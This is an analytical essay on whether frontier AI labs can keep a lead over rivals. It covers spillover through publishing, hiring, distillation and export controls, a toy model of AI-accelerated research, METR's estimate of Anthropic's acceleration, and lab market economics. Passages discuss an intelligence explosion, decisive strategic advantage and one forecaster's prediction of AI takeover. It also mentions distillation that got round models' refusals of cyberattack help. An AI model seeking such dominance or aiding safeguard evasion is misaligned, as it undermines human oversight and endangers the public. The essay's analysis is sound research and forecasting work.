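In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but in the worst case these still multiplied the work by a fixed factor for each extra variable.

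The hypothesis was that the exponent in any method's running time must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Both labs' models found a method that runs in 2^o(n) time, which means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as the problem grows.

OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, according to The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the accompanying machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. It is unclear which lab's model found its result first, but both labs had published by the end of October.

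Neither lab is likely to have copied the other, because Anthropic's model found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, and outsiders had no access to that model. But the two discoveries may not have been fully independent, since both labs' models probably learned from much of the same published mathematics. The inventors of the self-excited dynamo may likewise have drawn on the same source, a paper by Henry Wilde that they had read. According to Fortnow, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the result becoming public.

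### Published research, hiring and secrecy

Much of what a follower needs is public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that today's leading language models build on. Developers of open-weight models still publish both their models and reports on how they made them.

A follower can also learn from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which improved its answers by reasoning step by step. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months later, and DeepSeek published its method.

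Experience also helps labs catch up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at building language models. Its first GLM model dates from March 2021, well before ChatGPT, and few companies have worked on one line of language models for as long.

The closed labs protect themselves mainly by publishing less. Epoch has fairly confident estimates of the computation used to train many open models, but it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative and has none for most later closed models. This secrecy hides the details of a lab's methods, but others can still see what a model can do once it is on public sale.

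A leading lab also can't stop employees from leaving. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California law generally voids agreements that keep workers from joining a competitor. Meta recruited heavily from other AI labs in 2025. In April of that year, its Llama 4 Maverick scored only 133.5 on Epoch's index, behind several older models. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 155.1, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Hiring can't explain all of this gain, because Meta also had a great deal of computing power.

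A former employee may use general skills at a new job but not confidential files or code, a rule that is hard to enforce. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. A lab that sues a competitor therefore has to show more than that its employees left and the competitor improved.

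### Distillation and terms of service

To distill a stronger model, a follower sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. In a weaker form of distillation, the follower uses the stronger model only to grade its own model's answers.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this on a large scale. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that they used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of almost 700 per account. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but the companies it is accusing are its competitors. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the resulting models.

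Nobody has measured well how much distillation helps labs catch up. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the second half of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could be one reason, but catching up is easier than going first, and the index rewards skills that labs can readily train for. The comparison also focused on the two Chinese labs that had improved fastest.

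The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at cyberattacks. This would make sense if American models refused to give the answers Kimi K3 needed to learn from. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro soon did much better, so their developers either obtained such answers anyway or found another way to teach the skill. Mythos Preview is unlikely to have been the source of those answers, because Anthropic never opened it to the public.

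The leading labs' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. The labs enforce this mostly by detecting suspicious accounts and closing them. Suing is difficult when the customer is in another country and signed up under a false name. A lab could stop distillation almost completely by refusing to sell access, but it would lose the revenue from those sales.

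### Theft and patents

A follower that stole a leading model's weights would close the gap at once, because it could run the same model. None of the evaluations above attributes a follower's performance to stolen weights. In the best-known criminal case, which involved technical know-how, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-center software while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case shows that courts will punish theft, but the files were several years old by the time of the verdict.

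Patents have had little visible effect on who can build a competitive model. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019, and its competitors have since built their businesses on the same design. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively.

Patents are a weak barrier here. American courts are reluctant to allow patents on abstract mathematical methods, and an outsider can rarely tell which training method a competitor used inside its own data center. A patent also requires the inventor to publish the method. The large companies hold enough patents to countersue one another. Lawsuits are also slow. Edison's company waited more than six years for a final ruling on the filament, and an AI lead measured in months would be gone long before then. Patents on chips and manufacturing equipment are different because those products are easier for a competitor to take apart and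 examine.

### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the other barriers, these controls limit what a follower can do even if it knows exactly how the leader's model works. They also limit how many copies of a finished model a Chinese company can run for its customers.

Export controls have not kept Chinese companies far from the frontier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that several organizations in both countries compete near it. The controls may still have lengthened the Chinese companies' lag, but they do little to stop existing models from spreading. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best AI.

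Export controls may matter more as training requires more chips. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed blames export controls, China's immature chip technology and the American labs' crackdown on distillation. AISI's December result does not show such a slowdown in cybersecurity, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, too early to reflect a recent tightening.

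## Whether AI-assisted research can make a lead grow

Unlike the improved lamps that came out of General Electric's research laboratory, a better AI model can speed up the next round of research. A lead in AI might therefore widen by itself, provided the leader gains more from its own model than its rivals gain from copying. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at some of the leading labs, but none had pulled steadily ahead of the rest.

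### The argument for a compounding lead

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in which he called the result an "intelligence explosion."

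The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this would mean for competition in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. If the explosion takes less time than the usual lag between competitors, the leader can finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes years, several projects may go through it together.

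The argument that a small lead will grow has four steps:

1. A better model speeds up research on its successor.
2. The leading lab can use its best model before anyone else can.
3. Followers copy the resulting improvements more slowly than the leader makes new ones.
4. The gap widens, which speeds up the leader still more relative to the followers.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better models speed up research. The main difficulty is that researchers use up the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. AI progress can still accelerate if every doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. They think the evidence suggests this could happen even without more chips. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new methods often requires a lot of computing power,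 but they find possible ways around both bottlenecks. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add that progress also depends on how far software is from the best it could be and how much less each extra researcher contributes when many work in parallel.

These papers are about how fast AI as a whole would improve. If an explosion in AI progress reached every lab at once, their ranking would stay the same, so the argument for a growing lead also depends on the leader having exclusive use of its advances and rivals being slow to copy them.

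Labs have exclusive use of their best models for a while. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview more than three months before the public could buy a comparable model.

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that copying would be slow enough for a lead to grow. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI design and quickly uses it to find others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts from 2008 and in person in 2011, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson replied that innovations leak to competitors, and he titled one of his posts "Shared AI Wins."

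The frontier labs of 2026 are large companies, so one of them would need a much smaller breakthrough to get ahead of everyone else than Hanson's small team would. But large companies also leak information, and they have more employees who can leave.

### A simple model of feedback and spillover

A small model makes the disagreement more exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

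Let A be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability and B that of the follower's. The gap is x = A − B, so at x = 0.2 the leader is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as capable. Suppose that

dA/dt = g + d + rA

dB/dt = g + rB + s(A − B)

Here g is the yearly progress that both labs would make anyway, and d is the leader's independent edge, such as better staff or more chips. The feedback r measures how much a lab's own capability speeds up its research. The spillover rate s measures how quickly the follower closes the gap by copying. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

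dx/dt = d + (r − s)x

Progress that both labs share doesn't change the gap between them. If d = 0.2, r = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the gap settles at d / (s − r) = 0.2. At that point, the leader's edge adds 0.2 a year and feedback adds 0.1, while spillover subtracts 0.3.

Now suppose that AI becomes more useful for research and r rises to 1.7. Feedback is then stronger than spillover, and a gap that starts at 0.2 grows to about 1.19 in three years:

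x(3) = (0.2 + 0.2/0.2) × e^(0.2 × 3) − 0.2/0.2 ≈ 1.19

The table keeps d at 0.2 and s at 1.5 and starts every case from a gap of 0.2.

| Feedback r | Gap after three years | Leader's capability relative to the follower's | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | Stays at 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.9 times | Levels off at 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 2.2 times | Grows by 0.2 a year |
| 1.7 | 1.19 | 3.3 times | Grows faster and faster |

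A lead can therefore grow for years even when spillover is the stronger force. With r = 1.4, the gap eventually levels off, but only once the leader is more than seven times as capable as the follower. For the first few years, this would be hard to distinguish from a lead that never stops growing.

Strong feedback does not guarantee that the leader will stay ahead, because the outcome also depends heavily on the independent edge. With r = 1.7 but no edge, the gap would grow only from 0.2 to 0.36 in three years. If the follower had better staff or more chips, so that d was −0.2, the leader would lose ground unless the gap was already larger than 1.0.

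The model's main weakness is that it treats r and s as constants. In practice, s falls when a lab publishes less and rises when followers use AI to work out a competitor's methods. Feedback may also weaken if a lab has more ideas than chips to test them.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

Like lamp maker B in the earlier example, a follower can keep the same lag while the gap in performance grows. If the leader's capability rises by v a year on the logarithmic scale, and the follower reaches each level L years later, then the gap is

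x = vL

With a lag of four months and v = 0.6, the gap is 0.2. If progress doubles to 1.2 a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap becomes 0.4, and the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as the follower instead of 1.2 times. To keep the gap at 0.2, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

The lag of open-weight models, measured in months, shows no clear trend. The same lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, or 8 points on its index. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lag would be about 16 points. But a constant lag also means that the follower is speeding up as much as the leader, a few months later, as one would expect if the gains from AI-assisted research spread to everyone.

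### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

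They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

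Outsiders cannot check that last guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic went public, although METR took no payment for the work.

Other figures measure how much the labs use AI rather than how much they gain from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that AI more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic could do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in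 *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The METR findings made Davidson much more confident about the first link but only slightly more confident about the second, because limited computing power for experiments could still hold research back.

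Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. That counts against the extreme view that extra labor is nearly useless without more chips, but it doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. In the model above, r combines all three links, so such a cap would reduce r around the time AI took over most of the research.

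Google has given mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up its research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI-assisted improvement was a major factor in the quality and fast release of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

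Both statements could be true. If the work has also become harder, AI can do a large share of it without speeding up progress. Four releases in five weeks may also be versions of much the same advance. The October report is better evidence on speed because it compared measurements over time.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th fragment that actually came next, and the text has N fragments, then

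loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported loss for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own files (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent a year.

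The sevenfold increase is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved before then. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The test text was also small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison.

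gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power to spare. The timing fits. A model code-named Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in the trend, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI-assisted research caused the drop, it could continue.

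A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that makes a model more likely to repeat successful attempts at tasks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve.

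When OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, the capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that loss and capability diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

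### Whether one lab or several labs gain

One lab has already sped up without gaining a lasting lead. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist separates Epoch's capability scores by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, which put it ahead for a while. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up.

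nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic simply adopted it later. This would make AI assistance much less important than METR thinks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives the idea some support. Three of its four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

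On either explanation, OpenAI's advantage in speed lasted about a year. But AI did little of the research in 2024, so that episode is better evidence of how quickly methods spread than of how strong the feedback could become.

The frequent changes in first place since then also count against strong feedback. If r had exceeded s by 2.0, a gap would have doubled about every four months even without an independent edge, and one company should soon have pulled far ahead. Weaker feedback is harder to rule out. If r exceeded s by only 0.2, the gap would take three and a half years to double, and a competitor with better staff or more chips could easily reverse it.

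Followers can also speed up their research with AI, using open-weight models or the coding tools that leading labs sell to the public. Their tools may be several months behind the leader's. The leader's advantage from AI-assisted research comes only from that difference.

The labs are trying to reduce the spillover. According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks written descriptions of its research methods would help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the loss record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Competitors now know how much pretraining can be improved, although the record does not explain how OpenAI did it.

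Some methods may also be hard to use even after they leak. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that give large gains only in very large training runs. In an invented example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Davidson concludes that this would probably slow a software intelligence explosion only slightly. The effect on competition could be larger, because a follower with few chips might copy the method perfectly and still gain little.

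### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Several forecasters changed their minds in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields. He thinks these abilities will be even more useful in AI research, because labs care mostly about whether a new method works and can test it by experiment.

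*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, and possibly an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will set off an explosion within three years through better software alone. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that feedback would stay strong if the supply of chips were fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

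These forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, and none gives a probability that one lab will pull away. Whether one does depends on how far apart the labs are when the explosion starts. Erdil described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, or twenty times the ordinary pace. An open-weight developer eight months behind would not have started its own explosion by the time the leader's ended. A closed lab one month behind would go through most of the explosion at the same time as the leader, but its one-month lag would then equal twenty months of ordinary progress.

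## Whether capital and customers can entrench the leading AI labs

General Electric's factories, dealers and bankers helped it keep most of the lamp market even when rivals could make similar lamps. The leading AI labs have comparable assets in their chips, money and customers. So far these assets seem to limit how many companies can compete at the frontier, but they have not kept any one company in first place. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from half in 2023 to about a quarter in 2025.

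### How training costs limit the number of labs

A lab pays once to develop a model, however many people use it, and then pays for computing power each time someone does. If F is the yearly cost of development, c is the cost of serving a million tokens, and Q is the number of millions of tokens sold in a year, then

average cost = F / Q + c

The table uses invented figures, with F at $10 billion and c at $2.

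| Tokens sold in a year | Development cost per million | Serving cost per million | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 5 quadrillion | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| 10 quadrillion | $1 | $2 | $3 |

A lab with a tenth of the largest lab's sales has an average cost four times as high, so the largest lab can charge a price that would ruin the smaller one.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms can. In the example, one lab could serve 10 quadrillion tokens for $30 billion a year, while two labs would spend $40 billion between them because each would have to develop its own model. RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024) set out criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how companies produce AI models, and applied them to the market of the time. It examined general-purpose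 models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The products that other companies build on these models form a separate market, where development costs much less.

A market can meet this definition and still have several suppliers, provided customers pay enough to cover each one's development costs. Suppose customers spend S a year in total, a share m of that is left after serving costs, and the labs divide the market equally. The number of labs that can break even is then at most

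n = mS / F

| Situation | Customers' spending (S) | Share left after serving costs (m) | Development cost per lab (F) | Labs that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 5 |
| Development costs rise fivefold | $100 billion | 50% | $50 billion | 1 |
| Customers' spending rises fivefold too | $500 billion | 50% | $50 billion | 5 |
| Price war | $100 billion | 20% | $10 billion | 2 |
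| Small, cheap models are good enough | $100 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | 100 |

The margin m depends on how alike the models are. If customers saw no difference between them, competition would push the price down to the cost of running the models, and no lab could recover its development costs. Korinek and Vipra thought in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market was close to that point in late 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered running costs.

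Korinek and Vipra were mainly concerned that the computing cost of training frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Unless revenue grows as quickly, the market can support fewer and fewer labs. They left open whether costs or revenue would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twelvefold in one year, although part of that growth came from taking business from competitors.

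However, revenue growth does not guarantee room for more labs. If the best model wins a large share of customers, each lab has a reason to spend its extra revenue on training, so F rises along with S.

Serving customers also costs more than early writing on the subject suggested. Brookings' *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, described the cost of running a finished model as very low. According to press reports cited in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's gross margin was roughly 50 percent before it went public, so serving customers took about half its revenue. A larger lab saves nothing on this cost unless it also gets cheaper chips or runs them more efficiently.

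### Computing power

Control of chips could keep rivals out in two ways. A lab that reserves most of the available capacity leaves less for everyone else, and a lab with long contracts pays less than one that buys at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term computing contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A new competitor without long contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its computing.

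But the leading labs do not control the supply of computing power. Anthropic rents much of its own from companies that compete with it. Amazon and Google are its two largest backers, and it has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (The State of AI). SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). If even a competitor's owner will rent out its chips, a company with enough money can get chips.

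xAI's early history supports this. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three labs' models in a widely used comparison based on users' votes. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier.

The supply of chips is far more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centers. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own AI chips.

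Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the large cloud companies hold the real power. AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so if the boom ended, a newcomer could not buy a failed company's data center cheaply and use it to compete. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have the cash to keep replacing their chips. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic are junior partners of their suppliers.

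Anthropic's finances have weakened that argument. According to Nolan, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it is building its own computing infrastructure. It still depends on suppliers that compete with it, but it can now pay for alternatives.

### The $895 billion in spending commitments

Anthropic's filing to go public lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the listed commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

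Anthropic could make such promises because investors were willing to pay for growth. In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion and OpenAI's at $852 billion, and reported that each was looking to raise $60 billion. Google and Meta can draw on older businesses instead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $100 billion for 2024, and Meta about $62 billion. Forecasters expected the four largest American cloud companies to spend more than $500 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from about $325 billion planned for 2025.

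Spending on this scale keeps most companies out. A startup with a good idea and $1 billion could not train and serve a frontier model for the mass market. But high spending does much less to protect the leading labs from one another, because several of them can raise similar amounts.

The same commitments could also cause a lab to fail. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Another quarter of growth at the recent rate of 47 percent would close the gap by raising annualized revenue to about $100 billion. But growth had already slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, and Anthropic would still owe the payments if customers cut back.

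Some customers might reduce their spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, in which 40 percent had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Anthropic also depends heavily on its large customers. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 of them provided 74 percent of its revenue in the year to September, and the five largest provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026.

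Anthropic is not close to running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into stock. The operating loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. The financial risk is in later years, when most of the new computing capacity arrives.

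### Changes in market share

Companies measure the AI market differently, so figures from different sources do not form a single series. Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's share of all spending on generative AI at 39 percent at the end of 2023. Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, had 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives shares of what businesses spent on language models:

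| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's exact share deserves some caution. But other evidence confirms the direction of the change. Axios, citing data from the corporate spending company Ramp, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026.

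The lead passed from one company to another, but the three companies' combined share grew from 69 percent to 88 percent. We would expect this if high costs limit the number of competitors but don't determine which one leads.

Anthropic's advantage did not look secure by the autumn of 2026 either. Mowshowitz attributes its slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dissatisfaction with several of its models, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic also reported in its filing that it lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices on new models and contract discounts.

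### How quickly buyers move to a better model

The most detailed evidence on buyers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from almost every lab through one connection. A developer there can switch to another lab's model by changing one line of code.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each model version as a separate product because its abilities stay the same after release. A frontier version typically lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

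Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although Anthropic's competitors also released comparable models in those weeks.

These are shares of a fast-growing market. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. A lab can therefore lose most of its share without losing much revenue, as long as the market keeps growing.

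Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much buyers care about ability and price. In their model, a version one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times the share, other things being equal. Halving the price raises a version's share by only about 60 percent, because

2^0.69 ≈ 1.6

where 0.69 is their estimate of how strongly share responds to price. The true response may be larger, since expensive models may have advantages that the tests miss. Even so, the result suggests that a lab with worse models would find it hard to hold these customers with discounts.

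A lab's ability to build models lasts much longer than any single model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year. This may explain why the same few companies stay near the top while their individual products disappear quickly.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the leading company changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. But new Claude Sonnet models took customers mainly from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models, so at least some developers were loyal to Anthropic. This is compatible with the average that Zhang and colleagues found, which covers many companies' models over a year, whereas Demirer and colleagues looked at the immediate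 effect of particular releases.

### Why falling prices have not made AI cheap to sell

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen very fast, though the estimates differ:

| What researchers measured | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| Ability equal to GPT-4, over its first 16 months | About 90% |
| OECD price index for language models, January 2024 to April 2026 | Almost 80% |
| Price on OpenRouter, adjusted for ability and speed | 71% a year |
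| Ability equal to the best models of 2023, by late 2025 | About 99.9% |

The first figure is from Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* and the second is from *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026). The others are from Zhang and colleagues and from Demirer and colleagues. The OECD index implies a fall of about half each year, slower than the OpenRouter estimate. The index and the estimate cover different sets of models and adjust for quality differently.

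Labs rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Prices fall mostly because new models offer more for the same money. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because customers kept moving to better models. AI agents also use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a customer's bill can rise while the price of each token falls.

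A lab therefore cannot rely for long on a model it has already paid for. The leader and its competitors must all pay the development cost F in the earlier formula again every year. This makes it harder for newcomers to enter, but it also means a leading lab could lose its position within a year or two if it stopped investing.

### Switching costs and reputation

Large businesses probably face higher switching costs than the developers on OpenRouter, because they have to test a new model and connect it to their own systems. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that these costs will protect Anthropic after its lead on tests fades. It cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had 54 percent of the business market for AI coding and was built into the systems companies use to test and release software.

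The survey behind the market shares above partly supports this. Only 11 percent of business teams had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the firms using several gave one of them over 90 percent of their work.

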